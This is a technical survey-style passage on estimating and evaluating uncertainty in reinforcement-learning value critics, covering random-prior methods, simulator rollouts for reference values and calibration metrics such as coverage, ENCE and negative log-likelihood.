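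### One network in place of an ensemble

Random network distillation needs only two networks, a fixed network g with random weights and a network u trained to match g's output on the visited state-action pairs. The squared error (u − g)² is small where the agent has data and tends to stay large elsewhere.

This error measures only local novelty. In the chain it would be near zero at A and B, however little the agent knew about C. An agent can carry novelty back to earlier states by treating the error as an extra reward and learning its discounted sum, but that sum is not in units of return. For example, two coins that give rewards of ±1 and ±100 have the same novelty after 25 flips each, although the standard errors of their mean rewards are 0.2 and 20.

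Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, build the carrying-back into the training of u. Instead of matching g directly, u learns by temporal differences from a synthetic reward,

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a').$$

The reward is constructed so that g is a correct value function for it. If the data cover everything the policy does, u recovers g and the error vanishes. If the policy leads to something the data don't cover, the target for u contains an untrained prediction, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

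Suppose the agent has never flipped the coin, and the initial values are g(A) = 0.5, g(B) = −0.3, g(C) = 0.8 and u(C) = 0.2, where C stands for the flip:

1. At B the synthetic reward is −0.3 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −1.02, so u(B) becomes −1.02 + 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.84. The error is −0.54.
2. At A the synthetic reward is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77, so u(A) becomes 0.77 − 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.014. The error is −0.486.

The original error of −0.6 in C has been multiplied by 0.9 at each step, as the uncertainty about a real value would be.

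Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble with separate targets. The factor of one half is needed because the error is the difference between two independent draws, u and g. A single model with M output heads gives an estimate with exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separate critics.

The proof requires infinitely wide networks with identical architectures and independent random weights, trained on full batches with infinitely small steps. It also requires a fixed dataset and policy, no target network, and convergence, which temporal-difference learning does not guarantee. The proof applies to the kind of wide network whose variances became very small in the tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, so a method can match the ensemble exactly and still be overconfident.

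The equivalence also covers only ensembles whose members share the same data and differ in their initial weights. In the proof, the variance does not depend on the rewards, so the method detects missing data but not noisy data. If the agent flips the coin once, the synthetic reward in C is 0.8, u(C) becomes 0.8, and with tabular values every error in the chain drops to zero, even though the standard error of the coin's mean payoff is still 1.

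The main experiment tests the effect of missing data. An agent in a gridworld learns to open a door of a given color from a dataset with expert behavior for doors on two walls and poor behavior for doors on the other two. At the start of each episode, the agent may reject four of six colors and must then attempt one of the remaining tasks. The table shows the average return for the largest and smallest grids.

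| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| 3 critics with random priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| 35 critics with random priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Rejecting tasks by local novelty did worse than rejecting them at random, probably because the dataset contained most of the starting situations and its gaps only appeared in later states. The new method matched an ensemble of 35 critics. But the agent only needed the uncertainties to rank the tasks, so the returns don't show whether the uncertainties were the right size.

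### How a random prior leaks into the reward

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found another problem while developing DEVOTE, an exploration agent they published in September 2026. Their epistemic network predicts f(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z), where f is trainable, g is a fixed random prior and z is the random index. Under ordinary temporal-difference training, f minimizes

$$\left(\tilde r + \gamma \bar f(s',a',z) - f(s,a,z)\right)^2, \qquad \tilde r = r + \gamma g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z),$$

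where the bar marks the target network. The trainable part therefore learns from the real reward plus a change in the prior. With the values of g in the chain above and real rewards of 0, f would train on rewards of −0.77 at A and 1.02 at B. These are the synthetic rewards from the previous method with the sign reversed. There they were the intended signal, whereas here they are noise on top of the reward.

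With tabular values, the additions would eventually cancel, but a neural network fits them imperfectly, and bootstrapping passes the errors back to earlier states. The noise is worse when the prior changes quickly between successive states. For a Gaussian process prior with γ = 0.99, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10% of the prior's when one step covers a tenth of the length scale, and 88% when it covers a whole length scale.

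DEVOTE avoids this by splitting the trainable part into three networks, so that Q = b + rb + c + g, and giving each network its own loss:

$$\begin{aligned}&\left(r + \gamma \bar b(s',a') - b(s,a)\right)^2 + \left(c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z)\right)^2\\ &+ \left(\gamma(\bar{rb} + \bar c + g)(s',a',z) - rb(s,a,z)\right)^2\end{aligned}$$

The base network b learns the mean value from real rewards, and the prior plays no part in its training. The corrector c learns to cancel the prior at visited state-action pairs. The residual network rb learns the discounted sum of whatever remains uncancelled at later steps. If the remainder in C has a standard deviation of 0.6 across indices, the predictions have standard deviations of 0.54 at B and 0.49 at A.

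Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that, for fixed targets and sufficiently flexible networks, anything that minimizes the separated loss also minimizes the ordinary one. The reverse is not true, because the ordinary loss constrains only the sum of the parts, so errors in one network can offset errors in another.

The separation harms calibration. The losses for c and rb don't include rewards, so the spread over z depends on the prior and the visited states but not on the rewards. For example, a coin flip with rewards of ±100 gets the same uncertainty as one with rewards of ±1.

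### Testing DEVOTE's value estimates

To test the separated loss on its own, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for Cartpole Swingup, a task in which a moving cart must swing a pole upright. They trained only the critics, for two million steps, with five prior length scales and three random seeds. The test states came from six starting configurations, each with 20 pole velocities, and each state's reference value was the average return of 16 rollouts. They classed the third of the states that the policy visited least as unfamiliar and the third it visited most as familiar.

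On Cartpole, the separated loss gave a higher AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states and a higher correlation between uncertainty and value error across the length scales. Value estimates trained with it also matched the rollouts more closely, while ordinary training slightly overestimated the values and produced nearly uniform uncertainty. The paper shows the Cartpole AUROCs and correlations only as curves. On a simulated running robot, the separated loss improved both measures only at length scales of 2.5 and above.

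This is good evidence that the separation helps but limited evidence about calibration. The 120 test states lie along six smooth lines, so their errors are far from independent. Both methods predicted poorly in parts of the unfamiliar region, and the researchers state that their bands of one standard deviation are not calibrated confidence intervals. The paper also lists a discount factor of 0.998 for its agents in general and 0.99 for the reference values. Anyone repeating the test should check that the two match, since a constant reward of 1 per step is worth 500 with a discount factor of 0.998 and 100 with 0.99.

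The appendix does give figures for ordinary regression, where there is no bootstrapping. These are averages over eight standard datasets with the middle third of one input's range held out:

| Method | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Epistemic network, ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Epistemic network, cosine prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
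| Epistemic network, cosine prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the ordinary ensemble was clearly better at predicting where the errors would be large. The AUROC counts only unfamiliar inputs on which the model's error was larger than 90% of its errors on familiar ones, so it leaves out inputs where the model extrapolated well.

The full DEVOTE agent changes the uncertainty estimate again. Its residual network sums the absolute values of the remainders, which led to better exploration than summing the signed values. The agent's exploration bonus is therefore no longer a standard deviation of Q. For example, if ten independent normal remainders each have a standard deviation of 1 and there is no discounting, their signed sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, while their absolute values add up to about 8 on average.

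The agent also regularly moves the weights of the residual network and the exploring policy halfway back toward random values. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without these partial resets stopped exploring after the first corridor because its networks no longer adapted as the unexplored region moved.

DEVOTE, tested with five seeds per task, covered more of the state space than four other methods in a spiral maze and on the running robot, and matched the best of them on DeepSea. It also achieved the highest return on two harder control tasks. Removing the separated loss reduced coverage in all three exploration tasks. For each task, Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale that gave the best exploration, and these values ranged from 1 to 7.5.

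## Obtaining true values to compare against

To judge a critic's error bars, an evaluator needs the values that the error bars should contain. In a simulator, the usual way to get them is to replay the same moment many times:

1. Freeze the policy, so that its values stop changing.
2. Choose the states to test and save a snapshot of the simulator in each.
3. Load a snapshot and take the action under test, whatever the policy would have chosen.
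4. Follow the frozen policy to the end of the episode or to a fixed horizon, and record the discounted return.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The recorded returns are samples from Z, and their average is the reference value for Q. After m rollouts, the standard error of this average is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns.

### Choosing the policy and the states

Exploration noise during evaluation should match the critic's training targets. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) describes the usual noise-free settings, in which DQN takes the action with the highest Q and Soft Actor-Critic acts deterministically instead of sampling. Taking the highest-Q action suits a critic trained by Q-learning. If the critic's targets sample actions from a random policy, however, the evaluator should sample actions too. Diaz-Bone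 and colleagues also removed Soft Actor-Critic's entropy bonus from their critic's targets, so their reference values correctly sum only the rewards.

The simplest test states are those the policy visits, but they reveal little about unfamiliar states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore set some test states by hand, such as a cart pinned to the end of its rail with the pole hanging down. They used 30,000 visited states to estimate how familiar each test state was. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), a study of robot control, instead picks the 100 states where the choice of action is most ambiguous.

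Prasad collected 2,000 distinct states, ranked them by how strongly the critic's distributions implied a difference in risk between the two best actions, and tested seven states from each of seven bands, from the top 0.5% of the ranking to the bottom half. This method finds rare errors with little computation but over-represents them. Suppose a critic's 90% intervals contain the true value in half of the states in the top three bands and in 90% of the others. The top three bands hold 5% of all states but 21 of the 49 tested. The unweighted average coverage is 73%, but weighting each band by its size gives 88%.

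### What a snapshot must contain

Positions and velocities may not be enough to restart a physics simulation. According to *Simulation*, in the documentation for the widely used physics engine MuJoCo, the full set of inputs also includes the internal state of actuators, buffers for delayed signals, the clock and the previous step's accelerations, which speed up the solver. Two copies that share all of these inputs evolve identically. Leaving out the accelerations barely changes a single step, but in many physical systems such small differences grow exponentially until the trajectories diverge.

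Other simulators save less. According to ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*, the robotics simulator saves joint angles, poses and velocities, but not object textures, the poses of fixed cameras or the stiffness of the robot's controller. If training randomizes stiffness, restarting from a saved state can put the robot in a different environment without any error message.

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026), a study of critics for goal-reaching tasks, restored a simulated humanoid from stored positions and velocities and reproduced the recorded observation to numerical precision. Matching the observation would not reveal a wrong stiffness value, which affects only later motion. A stricter check is to replay the recorded actions after the restart and compare the rewards with those from the original run.

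Each rollout should restart from the state before the forced action, so that the action's outcome is sampled again each time. *Much Ado About Noising* executes each action once and starts all its rollouts from the resulting state, which is fine if the physics is deterministic. But if the action were a fair coin flip with a return of +1 or −1, every rollout would inherit the same outcome, and the reference value would be +1 or −1 instead of 0.

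### How many rollouts to run

Take the earlier agent that flipped the fair coin 25 times, so that its estimate has a standard error of 0.2. An evaluator who does not know that the true mean is 0 compares the agent's 90% interval with the average of m rollouts. The gap between the estimate and this reference has a variance of 0.04 + 1/m. If both averages are roughly normal, the share of correct intervals that contain the reference is

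$$2\Phi\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.04 + 1/m}}\right) - 1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Rollouts | Standard error of the reference | Apparent coverage of a correct 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 86% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 89% |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 90% |

Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the critic's estimate has a standard error of 0.2. A reference value averaged over 25 rollouts is as noisy as that estimate, so a critic that reports its uncertainty correctly looks overconfident. With 2,500 rollouts, the reference's standard error is a tenth of the critic's. Keeping that ratio takes more rollouts as the critic improves, and a critic with a standard error of 0.02 would require 250,000.

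Widening the interval to ±1.645 × √(0.04 + 1/m) takes less compute and allows for the noise in the reference. A correct critic then has 90% coverage for any m, but the test is less sensitive. If the critic's errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.2, coverage would be 59% with an exact reference but 70% with the widened interval and 25 rollouts.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues averaged 16 rollouts for each reference value, so its standard error is a quarter of the returns' standard deviation. When returns vary a lot, this makes the measured value errors noisier and tends to weaken their correlation with the predicted uncertainty. If the physics and the policy are both deterministic, a single rollout is enough.

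When estimating an average over states, adding states usually helps more than adding rollouts per state. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* ran five rollouts per action and started with 102 states in each maze, then increased this to 408 when the result for the humanoid was not precise enough. Suppose critic errors across states and returns within a state both have a standard deviation of 1. The average measured error over 102 states then has a standard error of 0.108 with five rollouts per state. Running 50 rollouts per state lowers it only to 0.100, while using 408 states with five rollouts each lowers it to 0.054 with less than half as many rollouts in total.

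Measuring quantile calibration averaged over states requires only one return per state, because each return is a draw from the true distribution that the critic is trying to predict. Comparing distributions at a single state requires many more returns. Prasad used 2,000 rollouts per action, of which about 100 fall below the true 5% quantile. With 16 rollouts, fewer than one would on average. Prasad ran 9.6 million rollouts in total for less than $9 of computing time, but mostly on very simple games.

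### How long each rollout should run

If every reward is at most r_max in absolute value, stopping after H steps changes the return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the bound is 13.4 at 200 steps and 0.004 at 1,000. To bring it below a tolerance ε, the evaluator needs

$$H \ge \frac{\ln\left(r_{\max} / (\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\right)}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

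which is 917 steps for ε = 0.01.

Extra rollouts do not reduce the error caused by cutting rollouts short. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step forever has a true value of 100, but 200-step rollouts always return 86.6, so a perfect critic would appear to overestimate by 13.4.

The horizon has to grow with the discount factor. Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps, which makes the truncation error negligible at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.998 the bound on that error would be 3.4. When rewards are rare, the bound can be far larger than the actual error. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* stopped after 300 steps, but its agents could earn only one reward, for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, a goal reached later would add less than 0.05, compared with a general bound of 4.9.

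The simulator's time limit can also cut a rollout short. If the critic is trained to bootstrap past this cutoff, the reference rollouts must continue past it too. Diaz-Bone and colleagues raised the episode limit to 10,000 frames for this reason.

### Copied random generators

Simulators produce chance events with a pseudorandom generator, whose internal state determines every later "random" number. Prasad's first experiment saved snapshots by copying the whole environment, including this generator. Every rollout from a snapshot therefore replayed the same future, and the supposedly true return distribution contained only a single value. This made all the risk predicted by the critics wrongly appear spurious. The code reported no error, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game with random events behaved deterministically.

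With the coin, all 2,500 rollouts would return +1, for example, and the reference's standard error would appear to be 0. A correct interval for the mean would almost never contain this reference.

Each restarted copy needs a new seed, but the order of setting the seed and restoring the game can matter. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, an interface to Atari games, the function that saves a game leaves out the random number generator by default. The function that sets a new seed also reloads the game, so calling it after a restore would erase the restored state. The evaluator therefore has to set the seed first and then restore a snapshot saved without the generator. A quick test is to run two rollouts with different seeds in a game known to be random and check that they diverge.

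Deliberately reusing random numbers can make comparisons between actions more precise. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* uses the same random numbers for every action within a repetition and new ones in the next, so each action is still evaluated over a variety of futures. If this makes the returns of two actions correlate at 0.8, the variance of their difference falls to a fifth of its value for independent rollouts.

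A reference value can also be deliberately computed for a single future. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a building ventilation study, fixes all future disturbances, so one rollout gives an action's exact value in that future. In a pilot test, the critic chose the best candidate action in only 5 of 10 states. These rollouts can rank actions for a known future, but they would be the wrong reference for a critic that predicts an average over possible futures.

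### Distances between samples are never zero

An evaluator can check a whole return distribution by measuring the Wasserstein distance between samples of predicted and actual returns. The measured distance is almost always positive, even when the two distributions are identical, because finite samples differ by chance. For two sets of n fair coin flips scored +1 or −1, it averages about 1.13/√n, which is 0.08 for 200 flips and 0.025 for 2,000. More generally, this error is proportional to σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns.

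Prasad measured the noise floor for a related quantity, the Wasserstein distance between two actions' returns minus the gap between their means. This quantity shows whether the actions differ in risk as well as average return. In a Breakout state where returns had a standard deviation of about 2.3, two samples of 200 returns from the same distribution gave a value of 0.07 on average and more than 0.22 in 5% of cases. A pilot version of the test, which counted anything above a small fixed threshold as a real difference in risk, had confirmed two-thirds of the critics' predicted differences, but all of these confirmations were noise.

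A fixed threshold cannot work because σ varies between states. Prasad therefore estimated the noise floor separately for each state, by splitting the rollouts of one action into two halves and measuring the same quantity between them. Both halves come from the same distribution, so any difference is noise. Repeating the random split gives a null distribution, the range of results to expect when there is no real difference. An observed difference counts only if it is larger than nearly all of these results. Each half should be as large as the samples in the real comparison. Halves of 1,000 have a noise floor about 40% higher than samples of 2,000, so using them would miss some real differences.

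### Why states from one run are not independent

Successive states in a run share most of their future rewards, so their logged returns are nearly equal. If rewards are independent with equal variance and the task never ends, the returns from two states k steps apart have a correlation of γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the correlation is 0.99 for neighboring states and 0.37 for states 100 steps apart. The average of the returns from 1,000 consecutive states is then no more precise than the average of six independent returns.

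Running separate rollouts from each snapshot, with separate seeds, prevents the returns from sharing the same future rewards. The critic may still make similar errors at many similar states, so the evaluator should take states from many episodes. Error bars should come from resampling whole episodes, or at least whole states. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* averages the rollouts for each state and then resamples the states. Treating its 510 rollouts per action choice as independent observations would have made the result look more precise than it was.

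### What hidden state does to a restart

A snapshot can contain information that the agent never had. Suppose someone has already flipped a coin and covered it, and the agent bets on heads. The agent's observation is the same whether the coin shows heads or tails, so the value of the bet is 0. But every rollout from a snapshot taken when the coin shows heads returns +1, even with a new seed each time.

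Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, explains that a correct restart has to draw the hidden state from the belief state, the distribution of hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done. If h is that history and b(s | h) the belief state, the reference value is

$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid h)}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

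Prasad approximated this by saving snapshots from up to 16 visits to the same observed state. To detect hidden information, Prasad divided the spread of the snapshots' mean returns by the total spread of returns. The ratio is about 1 for the covered coin, because the snapshot already fixes its outcome, and near 0 for a coin that has not been flipped yet. Prasad separately reported states with a ratio below 0.25. The method needs repeated visits to the same observed state, which are common in simple games but rare with camera images.

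In complex simulators, the belief state usually has to be approximated. Jiang shows that an approximation can pass a test on the next observation and still give wrong values. Suppose the coin stays covered for two steps, and the approximation always draws heads at the first step but draws correctly at the second. The next observation is a covered coin either way, so the approximation passes the test. But rollouts that draw the hidden state only once, at the start, always return +1. Redrawing it at every step fixes this example but can add a new error each time.

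Jiang bounds the error in the value that comes from drawing hidden states from an approximate distribution. If that distribution is off by 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), a single draw at the start changes the value by at most 1% of the largest possible return. If instead only the distribution of the next observation is known to be within 1%, and the evaluator redraws the hidden state at every step with 100 steps left, the bound is 100% of the largest return, so it guarantees nothing. This second bound also assumes that the rollouts use the same policy as the test.

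### Reference values without a simulator

A physical system allows only a rough version of this procedure. Prasad suggests returning a robot to a controlled starting position and concentrating the tries on states where the model predicts clearly different risks. With 20 tries, the reference has a standard error of 0.22σ, so only large errors in the critic would be detectable.

If the evaluator has only logged data, each complete logged return is one draw from Z under the policy that produced it. The evaluator can use these returns to test the critic's predicted quantiles for that policy. They can't use them to test an interval for Q at a single state, because the same state rarely occurs twice, but they can group states by predicted value and compare each group's average prediction with its average return.

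Many logs end before the return is complete. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, fill in the rest with a pseudo-return, which adds k observed rewards to a draw from a learned return distribution at the state reached after k steps:

$$\tilde G^{(k)}(s_t) = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_{t+k}).$$

If the critic under test supplies the last term of a k-step return, its errors partly cancel in the comparison. With γ = 0.99, a critic that overestimates every value by 10 appears to be off by 0.96 when k = 10 and by 8.7 when k = 200. Training a separate critic for the last term would reduce this problem, but the two critics may still share errors.

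Gan and colleagues also draw a random subsample of the logged steps to reduce the dependence between them. They weight the draw by how much more common each state is in the test population than in the log, because the logged states may differ from those where the user will apply the critic. They get these weights from a classifier trained to tell logged states from test states.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a policy other than the one that produced the log. Importance weighting, the most direct method, multiplies each logged return by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The per-step ratios multiply over time. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one chose 80% of the time, about 115 of 10,000 logged runs are expected to match it for 20 steps, and 0.14 for 50 steps.

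Checking one step at a time avoids this growth. To check their calibration condition on such logs, van der Laan and Kallus estimate the one-step target, reward plus discounted next prediction, with a doubly robust formula:

$$\hat Y = \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid S)\,\hat q(S,a) + \hat w(A\mid S)\left[R + \gamma v(S') - \hat q(S,A)\right].$$

Here q̂ is a model of the one-step target, and ŵ estimates the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action.

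Suppose the logged policy flipped the coin 80% of the time and otherwise took the sure payoff of 0.1, and the new policy always takes the sure payoff. The weight is then 1/0.2 = 5 for the sure payoff and 0 for the flip. If the model wrongly predicts 0.3 for the sure payoff, the target is 0.3 after a logged flip and 0.3 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.7 after a logged sure payoff. The average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.7) = 0.1, which is still correct. The average would also be correct if the model were right and the weight wrong. If both were wrong, with a weight of 4 and a prediction of 0.3, the average would be 0.14.

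These methods need overlap, meaning that the logged policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy would take. They also assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the logged action and its outcome. This assumption fails if, for example, a doctor chose a treatment because of a symptom that also affected the patient's outcome but was missing from the record. Such failures usually cannot be detected from the data alone.

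A critic can also have small one-step errors but large value errors. If it overestimates every value in a never-ending task by 5, its prediction exceeds the one-step target by only 5 × (1 − γ), or 0.05 with γ = 0.99. An evaluator therefore has to measure one-step errors about 100 times more precisely than value errors to detect the same bias.

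## Computing the calibration error

After the rollouts, the evaluator has N cases, each pairing a prediction with an outcome yᵢ. In a test of the return distribution Z, yᵢ is a single return that followed the state and action. In a test of an epistemic estimate of Q, yᵢ is the reference value, the average return over many rollouts. Most scores accept either kind of outcome, so a reported score means little unless the report states which kind was used. Malik and colleagues advise computing scores on data not used in training or in any later correction of the estimates, because reused data can hide overfitting.

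### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals, which run from lᵢ to uᵢ:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

Coverage should match the nominal level, such as 0.9 for 90% intervals. Lower coverage means the critic is overconfident, and higher coverage means it is underconfident. With N independent cases, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of √(0.09/N), which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and about 1 for 1,000.

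Coverage alone can be misleading. A critic has 90% coverage if its intervals are wide enough to contain every possible return in nine states out of ten and have zero width in the tenth, but none of those intervals is useful. Evaluators therefore also report the average interval width, as Gan and colleagues do for their 90% intervals.

The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) merges the two into one number. Let W be the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, and λ the nominal level. Then

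$$\text{CWC} = W\left(1 + \mathbf{1}\{\text{coverage} < \lambda\}\; e^{-\eta(\text{coverage}-\lambda)}\right),$$

where lower is better and η sets the penalty for missing the target. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, a comparison of calibration metrics for regression, use η = 50. With W = 0.2 and λ = 0.9, the CWC is 0.20 at 90% coverage, 0.74 at 88% and 2.64 at 85%. Intervals three times as wide with 99% coverage get 0.60, so the criterion prefers them to the narrow ones with 88%.

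The CWC at least doubles when coverage falls even slightly below the 90% target, which happens in about half of all finite samples for correct 90% intervals. Because the formula multiplies everything by the interval width W, intervals of zero width get a perfect score of 0 even if they contain none of the observed values.

The interval score avoids this loophole by charging for the distance of each miss. For a 90% interval, α = 0.1 and

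$$\text{IS} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

If returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the correct 90% interval, ±1.645 around the mean, has an average score of 4.1. An interval half as wide scores 6.3, one twice as wide scores 6.6, and one of zero width at the mean scores 16.0.

### Quantile calibration error

An interval tests one or two points of a distribution. To test more of it, the evaluator picks m probability levels pⱼ and measures how often the outcome falls at or below the predicted quantile for each:

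$$\hat p_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\{F_i(y_i) \le p_j\}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m |\hat p_j - p_j|$$

Here Fᵢ is the predicted cumulative distribution for case i. A good value is close to 0. For example:

| Nominal level | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 22% | 38% | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

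The gaps add up to 40 percentage points, so the mean error is 8 points. The critic is overconfident, because too many returns fall below its low quantiles and above its high ones. The range from the 10% to the 90% quantile contains 57% of returns instead of 80%. A normal distribution with the right mean and about 60% of the right standard deviation would produce almost exactly these frequencies.

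A reliability diagram plots the observed frequencies against the nominal levels. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. The points in the example form a flatter line that crosses the diagonal at 50%, and an underconfident critic's points form a steeper line. If a critic is biased, with the right spread but a mean that is too high by half a standard deviation, the observed frequencies are 22%, 49%, 69%, 85% and 96%, all above the diagonal. The mean error is then 14 points, and widening the distribution would not correct the bias.

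Researchers compute the error in several ways. Some sum the squared gaps, which gives 0.041 in the example, and others take the root mean square, which gives 9.1 points. Wibbeke and colleagues use "quantile calibration error" for a measure that first groups the cases by predicted standard deviation. Numbers from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. A small error also doesn't prove that a critic is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated critic tested at these five levels would show an average gap of about 3 points with 100 independent returns and 1 point with 1,000.

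A quantile critic such as QR-DQN needs this check even though its loss function targets quantiles. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* points out that quantile regression alone does not guarantee reasonable coverage. The simplest test uses the critic's own levels τᵢ, which avoids interpolating between its outputs.

The score's weakness is that it averages over all states. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Suppose every outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each case, the model independently draws a random number from the same distribution and predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centered at 0 with the number's absolute value as its scale. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, so the outcomes fall below each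 predicted quantile exactly as often as they should. The quantile error is zero in the limit of many cases, even though the predicted spread is random. Levi and colleagues also showed on synthetic data that random uncertainty estimates can pass the quantile test after recalibration.

### Expected normalized calibration error

The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues introduced, checks whether cases with a larger predicted spread really have larger errors. The evaluator sorts the cases by predicted standard deviation σᵢ, cuts the list into B bins with equal numbers of cases, and compares two quantities in each bin:

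$$\text{RMV}_b = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{i \in b}\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{RMSE}_b = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{i\in b}(y_i-\mu_i)^2}$$

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}$$

RMV is the typical error that the critic predicts, and RMSE is the typical error it makes around its predicted mean μᵢ. A good value is again close to 0. With three bins:

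| Bin | Predicted deviation | Actual error | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| High | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The ENCE is 1.2/3 = 0.4. Almost all of it comes from the low bin, where the critic is most confident and its errors are twice as large as predicted. An agent that trusts its most confident estimates would be acting on the worst-calibrated ones. The ENCE alone does not show this, so the bins are worth plotting too.

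Because the formula divides by the prediction, it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. A predicted deviation half as large as the actual error adds 1.0 to its bin, while one twice as large adds only 0.5. Underconfidence can never raise a bin above 1.

A critic can also reach an ENCE of 0 by predicting the same deviation everywhere, as long as it matches the average error. Levi and colleagues therefore add the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the σᵢ divided by their mean. It is 0 for the constant critic and about 0.53 for the one in the table. A high value is good only if the ENCE is low, since random deviations also vary a lot.

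The ENCE depends on the number of bins. If errors are normal and each bin has n cases, a perfectly calibrated critic's RMSE in a bin still differs from the predicted value by a fraction of about 0.56/√n on average. With 1,000 cases, such a critic has an ENCE of about 0.06 in 10 bins and 0.11 in 40. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) finds that the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins in both synthetic and real data, and concludes that comparisons need identical binning. For badly calibrated data, the number of bins barely affects the score.

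There is no fixed ENCE below which a critic passes. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) describes a test that doesn't need one. The evaluator computes the ENCE for a series of bin counts, fits a straight line to the results against the square root of the bin count, and checks whether the 95% confidence interval for the intercept contains 0. The line fits poorly below roughly 16 to 36 bins, and each bin should have at least 30 cases. Fitting from 36 to 100 bins would therefore take at least 3,000 independent states, which is a lot when every state needs its own rollouts.

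Noise in the reference values inflates the ENCE, just as it lowers the apparent coverage. In the earlier example, a critic whose standard error of 0.2 is correct has an ENCE of 0.41 instead of 0 when the references come from 25 rollouts. Comparing the measured error with √(σ² + s²/m) instead of σ, where s is the standard deviation of the m returns, removes this effect.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Coverage, quantile error and ENCE are not strictly proper. For example, the earlier mixture critic, which predicts the same blend of returns from 0 to 1 and from 9 to 10 for every state-action pair, has a quantile error of 0, and so does a critic with the correct distribution for every pair. A strictly proper score gives the correct critic a better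 expected score.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log f(y), where f is the predicted probability density and y is the outcome. For a normal prediction, it equals the training loss of the Gaussian head described earlier, averaged over the cases, plus the constant ½ log 2π ≈ 0.92. A lower NLL is better, but a value is meaningful only when compared with those of other predictions for the same outcomes. In the mixture example, the correct critic has a density of 1 at every return and an NLL of 0, while the mixture critic has a density of 0.5 and an NLL of 0.69.

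NLL has no lower limit, which is a problem in environments with deterministic parts. If 10% of the test states have a fixed return, and the critic predicts it exactly with a standard deviation of one millionth, those states lower the average by about 1.3, enough to hide serious errors elsewhere. Conversely, one return far outside a narrow prediction can dominate the average. NLL also requires a density, but C51 and QR-DQN put all their probability on separate points, so a return that falls between the points has an infinite NLL.

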